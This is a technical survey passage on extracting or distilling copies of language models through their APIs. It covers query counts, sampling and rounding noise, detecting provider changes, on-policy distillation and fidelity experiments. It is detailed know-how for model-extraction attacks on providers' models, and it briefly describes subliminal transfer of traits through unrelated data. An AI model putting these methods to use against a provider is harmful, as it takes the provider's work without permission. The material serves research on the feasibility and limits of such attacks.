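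## Where the classical assumptions fail for large networks

The guarantees for noisy linear systems assume that the measurement errors are independent, that the inputs are independent, and that the system never changes. They also assume that the set of candidate models contains the true system, and that the engineer will use the model on the same kind of input that produced the data. A language model behind an API violates all five assumptions. Some of the guarantees still hold, because their proofs need weaker assumptions than the textbook versions state.

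### Sampling noise

In the classical model, a reading is the system's true response plus an error unrelated to that response. An engineer can reduce the effect of such errors by averaging readings or using a stronger input.

A sampled token is a draw from the distribution that the copier wants to learn. Suppose the target answers "yes" to a question with probability p, and the copier scores each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0. The scores average p, and the noise is the difference between a score and p. When p is 0.5, every score is off by 0.5, so estimating p with a standard error of 0.005, a hundredth of that, takes 100² = 10,000 draws.

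This noise has variance p(1 − p) for a token with probability p, so its standard deviation shrinks more slowly than p as tokens get rarer. Estimating a probability of 0.0001 to within 10% takes about a million draws.

A copier can't make a prompt ten times stronger, but some APIs have a temperature setting with a similar effect. The API divides the logits by the temperature T before applying softmax, so a low temperature enlarges the differences between them. If only two tokens are likely, estimating the gap between their logits to a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100T²/(p(1 − p)) draws, where p is either token's probability at temperature T.

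| Temperature | Draws if the logits are tied | Draws if the gap is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 510 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 240 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 22,000 |

The formula is only rough when it gives a handful of draws, but the pattern holds. Lowering the temperature helps a great deal when the tokens are tied. When one token is ahead, lowering the temperature soon causes it to be drawn almost every time, so the answers no longer show how large its lead is.

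Sampling noise doesn't invalidate the sample-size guarantees. Stamouli and colleagues' bound for nonlinear models requires only that the noise average zero given everything before it, and that large values be rare. The noise here, a score minus its probability, meets both conditions. Training pools the draws from many prompts, so a copier doesn't have to repeat every prompt thousands of times, as long as what the copy learns from one prompt carries over to others.

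### Rounding errors that depend on other users

Identical prompts can get different answers even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always picks its most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes an experiment in which an open model, Qwen3-235B, answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

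The differences come from rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gets 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down both times. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. In the software that runs language models, the order of additions depends partly on how many requests are processed together, which depends on how busy the server is. The same batch of requests gives the same results every time, so Thinking Machines Lab attributes the differences to changes in other users' traffic and rejects the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

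When the lab fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. Fixing the order also made the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar option for another widely used program. In 50 trials, the normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs for the same prompt, and the deterministic mode produced one.

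Rounding errors are small, but they aren't the independent, zero-mean noise that textbooks assume. Two queries that arrive under the same load can have exactly the same error, in which case averaging their outputs doesn't reduce it. The errors also may not average to zero across different loads.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) tested several models and types of processor and found significant variation in token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, but almost none near 0 or 1. This follows from the softmax function, in which a small change in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much. A logit error of 0.01 changes a probability of 0.5 by about 0.0025, but a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.0001.

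An error of 0.0025 hardly matters to a copier who sees only sampled text, because sampling noise is larger until the copier has 40,000 draws. It matters more to someone who calculates weights from log-probabilities. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that at temperature zero, rounding changes the text where the two top tokens are nearly tied. Everything after that point can then differ.

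Rounding also limits how exact functional equivalence can be. The most common of the 80 Feynman texts appeared 78 times in 1,000, so a copy that always gave the same answer could match the target word for word in at most about 8% of attempts. Two answers from the target itself match no more often than that.

### Queries that depend on earlier answers

When inputs are independent, every sample adds new information. But someone copying a model may choose new queries based on earlier answers, and each token in an answer depends on the tokens before it. Martingale arguments show that the noise still averages out, and mixing arguments show when the data still covers the system's typical behaviour.

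Let e₁, e₂ and so on be the noise in successive tokens, where a token's noise is its score minus its true probability. The noise in the next token averages zero whatever came before, including the copier's reasons for sending the query. Since e₅ is already fixed when the target draws the ninth token, the product e₅ × e₉ also averages zero. The same is true of every other pair, so the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances, just as for independent errors.

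Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale difference sequence. The sum of 1,000 such errors has a standard deviation of at most about 16, whether the tokens come from one conversation or 1,000. Tsiamis and colleagues also allow each input to depend on all the earlier outputs in their definition of sample complexity.

Even if the noise cancels, the data may cover too little of the target's behavior. If a process mixes, meaning that it gradually forgets its past, a long enough recording visits every typical situation in roughly the right proportion. But a copier who asks 1,000 follow-up questions about chess gets good estimates of how the target talks about chess and learns almost nothing about how it discusses contract law.

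Stamouli and colleagues measure dependence with a matrix whose entries show how much the inputs up to one step can change the probabilities of later ones. The norm of this matrix is 1 for independent inputs and grows in proportion to the number of samples N if every input repeats the previous one. Their theorem requires the square of the norm to grow more slowly than N. The closer its growth comes to that limit, the more samples are needed before the bound applies (the burn-in time).

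*Single Trajectory Nonparametric Learning of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Ziemann, Sandberg and Matni, 2022) proves bounds for much larger classes of nonlinear functions, again from a single recording. Its best rates hold if, for example, the system is contractive, meaning that each step shrinks the distance between any two states to at most L times what it was, where L is below 1. The term in the bound that reflects coverage is proportional to 1/((1 − L)²N), where N is the number of samples. If L rises from 0.5 to 0.99, keeping that term the same therefore takes 2,500 times as many samples.

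Linear systems, by contrast, can be easier to identify when the effect of past states fades slowly. The bound for nonlinear systems doesn't account for this benefit, so it may overestimate how hard they are to identify when that effect fades slowly.

A copier using an API can get independent data more simply, by drawing prompts independently and starting a new conversation for each. The conversations are then independent, although the tokens within each one are not. The copier needs enough conversations to cover the target's behaviour, and a few very long ones are not sufficient.

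### A target that changes

If the target never changes, a copier can combine old and new answers. But suppose the target returns "yes" with probability 0.9 before an update and 0.5 afterwards, and the copier collects half its answers in each period. Its estimate of the probability converges to 0.7, which is wrong for both versions, and collecting more answers in the same proportions won't correct it.

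Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes at 189 endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the log-probabilities for the first token of the reply. Because these fluctuate between requests, they compared the average of 24 consecutive readings with the average of the next 24. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a month-long extraction has about a 7% chance of spanning a change.

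The true rate could be higher or lower. The researchers counted only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation, and no provider confirmed any of them, although one, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. All but three of the 37 shifts involved open-weight models. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no change in a combined 6.9 years of tracking, but at 95% confidence this allows a rate of up to about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year.

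Chauvin and colleagues also tested their method on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. In the table, a score of 1 means a method always separates altered from unaltered models, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

| What the method compares | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
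| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Sampled text from 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues therefore developed a test for detecting model changes that needs only text (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). It uses "border inputs", prompts that leave two or more tokens tied as the most likely. At the lowest temperature, such a prompt gives a mixture of answers, and a tiny change to the model breaks the tie and leaves only one. They prove that as the temperature approaches zero, border inputs become infinitely sensitive to almost any small change, while the sensitivity of all other prompts falls to zero.

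The method finds border inputs by sending random prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the production APIs tested. The whole method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only text output.

Someone copying a model could run such a check every day and discard the older answers after an alarm. When a system changes gradually, control engineers give older data less weight. But if each sample counts 1% less than the one after it, the estimate never becomes more precise than an ordinary average of 199 samples, so a longer recording eventually stops reducing the error.

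The system behind an API can also vary from one request to the next. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's responses in 2025 and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Hidden instructions can change too. Three times that year, rogue employees or a bad update modified the instructions for xAI's Grok on X. A provider may also alter answers on purpose to hinder copying.

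Some providers may quietly answer a share of requests with a cheaper model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the detection of such differences as a comparison between two sets of samples, one from a reference model and one from the API. An honest API may still fail to match the reference, because providers choose their own temperatures, penalties for repetition and default instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for this in three steps:

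1. Score how surprising each answer is under the advertised model.
2. Choose the temperature at which the scores average as close to zero as possible, which absorbs differences that affect all the answers.
3. Count the answers that still stand out, and compare the count with what legitimate configurations produce.

In 13 of 16 settings, when a provider substituted 10% of answers, the test caught it at least 69% of the time using 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents. The test wrongly flagged each of 26 endpoints that made no substitutions at most 6.9% of the time. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test almost never caught a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests.

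This test requires the weights of the advertised model, so someone copying a closed model can't use it. They can check whether the API has changed since last week, but not whether it has always mixed two models. A constant mixture, like a hidden instruction that never changes, becomes part of what they copy.

### Long memory and billions of parameters

A short window of recent inputs is enough to predict the output of a stable linear system because the effect of older inputs dies away. Attention has no such built-in decay. If the first page of a contract names the buyer, a model's answer to a question about the buyer can depend on that name 50,000 tokens later.

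The limit on a model's context keeps its memory finite, but the window then has to cover the whole context. If the vocabulary and the context are both 100,000 tokens, a linear model with one weight for each vocabulary token at each position needs ten billion weights for every output score. Contraction also fails if the state is the text itself, because two texts that differ in one early word still differ in that word after both grow by the same 50,000 tokens.

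Agents can carry information even further. The web-browsing agents in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) see only the latest page but keep everything they have written, including their notes. In one task, an agent buys several products and sends the user all the confirmation codes at the end. If it failed to write down a code early on, that code would be missing from the last message.

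A copier can still learn such behaviour from examples, but tests on short prompts can't guarantee fidelity in long conversations.

The number of parameters causes a different problem. Stamouli and colleagues' bound on the mean squared error is proportional to the number of parameters times the noise variance, divided by N. For a copy with four billion parameters, a constant of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, predicting a token's probability with a typical error of 0.01 would take ten trillion samples. Yet Griot and colleagues trained a capable nine-billion-parameter copy on about 280,000 questions. They measured accuracy, not errors in probabilities, but their result suggests that the parameter count is a poor guide to how much data a pretrained copy needs.

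The bound doesn't strictly apply to such a copy. It requires the squared distance between any candidate's parameters and the true ones to be at most a fixed multiple of the average squared difference in their predictions. Rescaling a ReLU unit changes the parameters but not the predictions, so no fixed multiple is large enough.

Theorists can avoid this problem by counting functions instead of parameters. The metric entropy of a class is the logarithm of the number of functions needed so that every member is within a distance δ of at least one of them. Rescaled versions of a network compute the same function, so they count only once. Ziemann and colleagues show that, for systems that mix or contract, the error falls like N^(−1/(2+q)) if the metric entropy grows like δ^(−q) with q below 2. When q is 1, halving the error takes eight times as many samples, compared with about four times for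 a model with a fixed number of parameters.

Error falls much more slowly with additional samples when the model has many inputs and the copier has little prior knowledge. If the copier knows only that the target is a function of 15 numbers with a limited slope, even the best method needs 2¹⁷, or about 130,000, times as many samples to halve its error. Prior knowledge reduces this number by narrowing the set of possible functions, but no one can calculate the reduction for a pretrained copy without knowing which functions its training can produce.

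These theorems also assume that the class of candidate models contains the target, but a small copy of a large model usually can't reproduce it exactly. More data then leads to the best fit the class allows on the inputs the copier used, as with a linear model of the wrong form, and that fit may be poor on other inputs.

### When the copy reads its own output

Engineers can test a model by one-step prediction, in which it uses the system's real past outputs to predict the next one. In a simulation, the model uses its own past outputs instead. Ljung's linear model of a rotating body was almost perfect at one-step prediction but almost useless in simulation.

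Whether small errors grow depends on the system. Suppose the target multiplies its state by a at every step, the copy multiplies its state by a + 0.01, and both start at 1.

| | Error after 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target 0.9, copy 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00005 |
| Target 1, copy 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.70 |

Both copies predict one step ahead equally well. In the stable system, the influence of past states fades, so the copy's errors die out, but in the other system they accumulate.

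Training a copy on the target's text is a form of one-step prediction, in which the copy learns to predict each token from the target's preceding words. When the copy is used, it continues from its own output. An early mistake that the target would never make can lead it into text unlike anything in its training data, where further mistakes are more likely. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* calls this compounding error.

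Suppose a copy has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each token when the preceding text resembles its training data. If it recovers immediately after each mistake, the expected number of wrong tokens grows in proportion to the length of the answer, but if it never recovers, every token from the first mistake onwards is wrong.

| Length of the answer | Expected wrong tokens if it recovers at once | If it never recovers |
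|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 tokens | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 tokens | 1 | 368 |

Without recovery, the expected number of errors at first grows with the square of the sequence length. In DAgger, an older method from robotics and game playing, the learner acts and an expert says what it should have done in each situation it reached. Ishmam and Marino note that errors then grow linearly instead of quadratically.

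On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models. The copy writes an answer, and the target computes its own probability for each token given the text before it. The penalty for a token is log q − log p, where q is the copy's probability and p is the target's. A token with q = 0.5 and p = 0.01 has a penalty of 3.9, and the penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal. The average penalty over the copy's own text is the reverse KL divergence, which training reduces.

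Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the method with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The copy treated it as arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The method penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning most heavily. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it.

In the lab's main experiment, an eight-billion-parameter model scored 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, after training on 400,000 prompts with answers written by another model. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. By extending the earlier trend, the lab estimated that ordinary training would have needed about 1.6 million more prompts to reach the same score. The estimate is uncertain, and the ten-point gain represents only three of the 30 problems in AIME 2024,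 but the estimated difference in prompts is about twentyfold.

For a linear system, choosing each input based on earlier outputs helps mainly by showing when to stop querying. It helps more when copying a language model, because the person copying it can't tell which contexts the copy will reach until the copy starts generating text.

The method needs the target's log-probabilities for text that the copy wrote, but a closed API may return none, or only those for its own replies. If the API lets the caller supply the start of a reply, the copier could request the next token at each position. A 1,000-token answer would take 1,000 queries.

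Other methods rely on text alone. Chen and colleagues describe an adversarial method in which a second network learns to tell the target's answers from the copy's, while the copy is trained to fool it. Their own method, which contrasts the target's answers with the copy's earlier ones, trained ten times as fast as the adversarial one.

Ishmam and Marino use the target as an editor. Their copy attempts tasks on websites, and the target, GPT-5.5, finds the first mistake in each failed attempt and rewrites the copy's response at every step from there on. For a four-billion-parameter copy, the success rates on the websites used in training were:

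| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitating the target's successful attempts | 29.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 30.4% |
| Target takes over after the mistake and finishes the task | 25.6% |
| Target edits the copy's own attempt | 41.1% |

The target succeeded in 70.9% of attempts. Letting it take over helped less than editing, probably because everything after the takeover happened in situations the target had created. The copy's success rate fell to 33.0% when the target wrote its corrections in its own style instead of the copy's. Editing in the copy's style improves task performance, but it makes the copy's writing less like the target's. A copier who wants high fidelity would have to train on corrections in the target's style, which are harder to learn from.

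### Which guarantees survive

| Classical guarantee | Does it hold for a large language model? |
|---|---|
| Averaging N answers divides the error by √N | Yes for sampling noise, until rounding errors dominate |
| Noise cancels even if each query depends on earlier answers | Yes, because each token's noise averages zero given the past |
| One long recording covers the system's typical behaviour | Only if the process mixes; independently chosen conversations are safer |
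| Old and new answers can be combined | Only while the model, its instructions and its routing stay the same |
| A short window of past inputs is enough | No, because an early token can matter throughout the context |
| The error is proportional to the number of parameters divided by N | Not for networks whose parameters the outputs can't identify |
| More data brings the copy closer to the target itself | Only if the copy can represent the target and training finds the right fit |
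| Accurate one-step predictions give accurate long outputs | Only if errors die out; training on the copy's own text can help |
| Accuracy on random inputs implies accuracy on every input | No, because this relies on the target and the copy both being linear |

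## How closely trained copies match in experiments

No theorem yet gives a usable query count for copying a large neural network, so the best evidence comes from experiments that train copies and measure how closely they match the original. These fidelity scores can mislead, because two models can agree simply because both are right. It can also be hard to tell whether a score was limited by too few queries, the wrong queries, poor training or a poor starting point.

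### Early copies of classifiers

After Tramèr and colleagues' 650-query attack in 2016, other researchers attacked neural networks, and Jagielski and colleagues sort these attacks by goal. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues (2017) received only labels from the target and aimed for fidelity, because an input that fools a faithful copy is more likely to fool the target too. The *Knockoff Nets* attack (2019) used class scores, and its only goal was task accuracy. In 2020, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues copied language services built on BERT, an early pretrained language model.

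Jagielski and colleagues targeted a much larger model, an image classifier with 193 million parameters trained on a billion Instagram images. To copy it, they queried it with either a tenth or all of ImageNet, a public collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For comparison, they trained the same network on ImageNet's own labels, without any queries. The scores below allow five guesses per image.

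| Images | Source of the labels | Queries | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | ImageNet | None | 83.5% | 85.0% |
| A tenth | The target | 130,000 | 84.8% | 86.4% |
| All | ImageNet | None | 93.7% | 95.1% |
| All | The target | 1.3 million | 94.3% | 96.2% |

Training a copy on the target's answers instead of labels from another source raised fidelity by 1.4 points with a tenth of the images and by 1.1 points with all of them. Using ten times as many images raised fidelity by about ten points with either set of labels. A copy trained using 1.3 million queries reached 96.2% fidelity, but it could have reached 95.1% without any queries.

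### A larger query budget

The value of extra queries depends on what else the copier has, as Jagielski and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments showed. The target model was 95.75% accurate, and the copier also had unlabelled images, which were the part of the target's training set not used as queries.

| Queries | Fidelity with the queried images only | Fidelity with unlabelled images as well |
|---|---|---|
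| 250 | 53.6% | 88.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.0% | 91.4% |
| 4,000 | 87.4% | 94.0% |

Sixteen times as many queries added 34 points in one case and five in the other.

Most of the benefit from the unlabelled images was a gain in capability. Subtracting a copy's accuracy from its fidelity gives the share of inputs on which it repeats the target's mistake minus the share on which it corrects one, because the inputs that both models get right cancel out. With 4,000 queries, this difference was 0.86 points without the unlabelled images and 0.70 with them. Since the target was wrong on 4.25% of inputs, the copy trained without the unlabelled images repeated between 20% and 60% of its mistakes, and the copy trained with them repeated between 16% and 58%. The unlabelled images added almost seven points of fidelity, with no sign that the copy repeated more of the target's errors.

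In Liu's benchmark of six extraction methods for language models, the target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and every copy started from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy is the average over six standard tests. Fidelity is the average BERTScore on 3,000 open-ended prompts, which compares two answers by the meaning of their words in context. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and unrelated texts score about 0. Four of the methods ran at three budgets:

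| Method | Accuracy after 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 queries | Fidelity after 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7% / 61.1% / 60.5% | 0.343 / 0.337 / 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.9% / 61.1% / 61.4% | 0.344 / 0.338 / 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7% / 61.1% / 56.3% | 0.337 / 0.073 / −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.9% / 59.1% / 57.7% | 0.350 / 0.349 / 0.350 |

SeqKD trains the copy on the target's complete answers. SODA adds a step that contrasts those answers with the copy's own. Model Leeching keeps only the part of each reply that answers the question. QEDKS starts from three questions and generates the rest from templates and follow-ups.

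Increasing the queries a hundredfold didn't improve fidelity for any of the four methods, and it improved accuracy only for SODA, by 0.6 points. One likely reason is that the copies had hardly changed at the smallest budget. SeqKD updates the weights once per 32 answers and goes through the data once, so 100 queries give about three updates on a single processor. Its fidelity of 0.343 probably comes almost entirely from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself, though the benchmark's budget results don't include that model's score before training.

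The drop at 10,000 queries looks like a training problem. The share of repeated four-token sequences in the SeqKD copy's answers rose from 12% to 46%. QEDKS didn't have this problem with the same number of queries, but its queries and training settings both differ from SeqKD's, so the comparison can't show which of them prevented it.

Model Leeching shows most clearly that a copy can match another's capability without matching its fidelity. At 1,000 queries it was as accurate as SeqKD, but its fidelity was 0.073 compared with SeqKD's 0.337, as one might expect from a copy that never trained on the target's full replies. The two remaining methods, LoRD and GAD, also train on the copy's own attempts. At 1,000 queries both were less accurate than SeqKD and had lower fidelity, at 0.289 for LoRD and 0.148 for GAD.

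A smaller experiment includes the missing baseline. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, Hasan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on answers from the 3B version of the same model and measured the similarity between numerical summaries of the two models' answers, where 1 means identical.

| Queries | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
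| Similarity | 0.788 | 0.834 | 0.845 | 0.853 | 0.862 |

The first 500 queries helped more than the next 3,500. Between 500 and 4,000 queries, each doubling closed about 6% of the remaining gap. At that rate, halving the gap would take about 2,000 times as many queries, or eight million. Three doublings are weak evidence for such a long extrapolation, but the extra queries clearly helped little. Hasan also found no clear trend in how often the two models agreed on whether to refuse a request, which stayed between 86% and 88% as queries increased.

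### Scaling laws for distillation

Copies that start from random weights need far more data, but their progress is easier to predict. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained targets and copies with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. By comparison, 10,000 answers in Liu's benchmark come to at most 15 million tokens. The copies learnt from the target's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, and their results fit this formula:

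L_copy = L_target + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L is a model's loss on ordinary text, where lower is better. N is the number of parameters in the copy, and D is the number of tokens it trained on. The factor g depends on how good the target is and how good the copy would have become by training on the text alone. The other letters are positive constants. The formula predicts the copies' losses to within about 1%.

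For a copy of fixed size, the term A/N^α stays the same no matter how many tokens the copier collects, so collecting more eventually stops helping. The formula also covers only capability, because the loss compares each model with real text, not with the other model. Some copies had a lower loss than their targets, whereas a perfect copy would have the same loss.

Busbridge and colleagues measured fidelity separately, as the KL divergence between the target's probabilities and the copy's. The divergence grew as the targets became more capable. Beyond a certain point, a better target produced a worse copy, an effect known as the capacity gap. They also found that, given enough tokens, ordinary training on text works at least as well as distillation. High capability after a very large number of queries is therefore weak evidence that the copy learned much from its target.

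### Choosing the queries

Active learning means choosing each query for the information its answer is likely to give. This can save many queries when the target is a simple rule. Suppose a classifier changes its label at one unknown point between 0 and 1. A copier who keeps halving the interval can locate that point to within 0.001 with ten queries, while random inputs would take about a thousand. Chandrasekaran and colleagues pointed out the link between active learning and extraction in 2018, and used active learning to seek functional equivalence with linear classifiers that return only labels.

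Hasan compared three ways of choosing prompts to copy a language model. After an initial 500 queries, the first method chose the prompts on which the copy and the target differed most, the second did the same within each category of prompt, and the third picked prompts at random in fixed proportions from each category. The target, the copy and the budget were the same, so only coverage varied. With 2,000 queries, the similarity scores were 0.8515, 0.8511 and 0.8533, in that order.

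Those differences are probably due to chance. Only 4,000 training prompts were available, so all three copiers should have used the same ones at the largest budget, yet their scores still varied by 0.0028. The gaps between strategies at 1,000 and 2,000 queries were no larger than that. Choosing prompts by disagreement also requires the target's answer to every candidate, so a real copier would have paid for all the answers before choosing. A practical version would have to predict the disagreement before querying the target.

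For images, the kind of query matters more. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues copied a group of five networks that classified CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They changed the query images while keeping the target and the copy's architecture fixed. The copy agreed with the target on 84.5% of test images when they cropped and flipped the photographs, and on 86% when they blended pairs of photographs. Noise and images from unrelated sources did worse than ordinary photographs on every measure.

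Stanton and colleagues also ran a control that few extraction studies include. They trained copies of a different target in the same way and found that these copies often agreed with the original target nearly as much. Much of the 86% agreement therefore comes from the shared task rather than anything specific to the target.

Another test compared images the target had trained on with images it had never seen. The unseen images gave higher fidelity but lower accuracy. Using both gave the best results overall, but agreement was still only about 85%.

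### When a copy could match its target but doesn't

Stanton and colleagues tested whether the copies did not fully match the original because they were trained on too few answers, or because training fails to find a matching network even when the answers are sufficient.

In an easy case, the target was a small network that recognised handwritten digits with about 85% accuracy, and the copy had the same architecture. With enough images, the copy agreed with the target on more than 99% of the test set, including many of its mistakes. In a repeat of the experiment on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-56, a deeper network, agreement stayed below 80%, even with 50,000 synthetic images added. The copy again had the same architecture as the target, so it could have matched it perfectly.

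The copy did not fully match the target even on the images it was trained on, so a lack of data was not the only problem. It matched on 95% of them with the synthetic images included, but on only 60% with heavily altered images (rotated, flipped and recoloured). Yet the heavily altered images led to better agreement on the test set than images with some milder changes, which were easier to fit. More varied queries rule out more wrong copies, but they also make it harder for training to find the right one.

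Longer training helped only a little. For a smaller network, ResNet-20, agreement on the training images rose from 79% after 300 passes through the data to 83.3% after 5,000. Changing the training algorithm from SGD to Adam reduced agreement.

Finally, the copy began training from a mixture of the target's finished weights and random ones. When the target's weights made up a quarter of the mixture or less, training produced a different network that often disagreed with the target. When they made up 37.5% or more, agreement rose to almost 100%. The answers, architecture and training method were the same in both cases. The copy failed because of its starting weights, so more queries of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

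The methods that recover small ReLU networks exactly avoid this difficulty, because they calculate the weights directly.

### Does higher fidelity make a copy more capable?

A copier who only wants a capable model may not care how closely the copy matches the target. Whether a close match helps depends largely on how much better the target is than a model the copier could train without it.

In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied only the number of training images. For each copy, they also trained a counterpart on the correct labels for the same images. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100.

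| Share of the target's training data | Trained on correct labels | Trained on the target's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 22.2% |
| 10% | 35.4% | 60.8% |
| 20% | 53.2% | 69.9% |
| 40% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| 100% | 74.4% | 76.5% |

Training a copy on the target's scores for 40% of the images worked as well as training it on the correct labels for all of them. The benefit shrank when the target returned only its top label, so much of the useful information was in the scores for the other classes. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that the copies that gained the most accuracy over their twins also gained the most agreement with the target, though no copy reached 100% agreement.

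In language models, a copy's improvement is more weakly linked to its agreement with the target. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, trained copies with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found no significant correlation between the two on 12 of 14 mathematics and common-sense tests. On the other two tests, both in mathematics, copies that agreed more with the target had improved less. Similarity between the copy's written reasoning and the target's didn't predict improvement either.

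These correlations can't isolate the effect of fidelity because they combine copies of different sizes, and size has a large effect of its own. Distillation raised the smallest Qwen copy's average mathematics score by 10.4%, but the largest one's by only 0.2%. The copies did depend on the target's answers, however. When Ramesh and colleagues added strong random noise to the target's logits, one copy's accuracy in mathematics fell from 56% to 6%.

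The two studies are compatible. An image classifier trained on 2% of the data has learned very little, so when it agrees with the target, it is usually right. A pretrained language model can already solve many of the problems, and it can improve at them in a different way from the target.

### What the copy starts with

A pretrained copy may resemble its target before the first query. Before being trained to imitate their targets, Hasan's Qwen copy had a similarity of 0.788 to its target and the Llama copy had a similarity of 0.814. Both copies started as instruction-tuned models from the same families as their targets.

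Liu's benchmark suggests that a copy matches its target more closely when it starts from a model that already has instruction training. In a second set of experiments, the target was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the copies started from Qwen2.5-7B, which had no instruction training. SeqKD's fidelity after 1,000 queries was −0.019, compared with 0.337 for the Llama pair after the same number. QEDKS, which uses a learning rate ten times as high and goes through the data twice, reached 0.142. The target also changed between the two sets of experiments, so the starting model may not explain the whole difference.

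Models that share a starting point can also pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data, an effect called subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They then trained another model on those numbers alone. The second model sometimes acquired the obsession, giving answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model.

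None of the queries involved the behaviour that passed from one model to the other, but the two models had the same starting weights. The same weights may plausibly affect both the numbers and the talk of cats, so training a near-identical model to reproduce the numbers also moves its other behaviour closer to the target's. As its title indicates, the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This claim is harder to test on OpenAI's models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

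In image networks, by contrast, sharing starting weights hardly helped. When Stanton and colleagues gave a copy the same random starting weights as its target, agreement was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% when the starting weights differed. Jagielski and colleagues matched both the starting weights and the order of the training data for their clothing classifier, and fidelity rose only from 93.4% to 93.7%.

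The difference may be due to how far the target has moved from the shared starting point. Training from random weights changes a network greatly. An instruction about cats or brief fine-tuning changes a pretrained model's behaviour much less, so the copy begins close to its target. Stanton and colleagues' results with mixed weights suggest that this closeness is what matters. If so, a fine-tuned version of an open model should be much easier to copy faithfully than a model whose starting weights are secret, even with the same queries.

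### Telling the copy from the target

Similarity scores don't show whether anyone could tell two models apart. Hasan borrows a test from cryptography for this. A coin toss decides whether the target or the copy will answer. An adversary sends up to q prompts, reads the answers and guesses which model wrote them. The adversary's advantage is the distance between the probability of a correct guess and one half:

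advantage = |P(correct guess) − 1/2|

A copy is (ε, q, t, 𝔸)-behaviourally indistinguishable from its target if no adversary in the class 𝔸, using at most q queries and a computing budget of t, has an advantage above ε at telling them apart. Any claim of indistinguishability also depends on the prompt distribution.

Hasan wrote templates to generate 5,000 prompts in ten categories, including coding, summaries, ambiguous requests and questions that call for caution. The copies trained on the target's answers to 4,000 of the prompts, and the adversaries used the other 1,000. Two adversaries were small text classifiers, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which took a prompt and one answer as input. The third was a Llama model that received both models' answers and was asked to pick the target's. It compared each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and only consistent choices counted.

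| Adversary | Models | Correct before the copy's training | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Qwen | 77.8% | 59.8% |
| DistilBERT | Llama | 64.9% | 54.5% |
| RoBERTa | Qwen | 58.4% | 55.3% |
| RoBERTa | Llama | 65.7% | 49.9% |
| Llama judge | Qwen | 65.8% | 58.1% |

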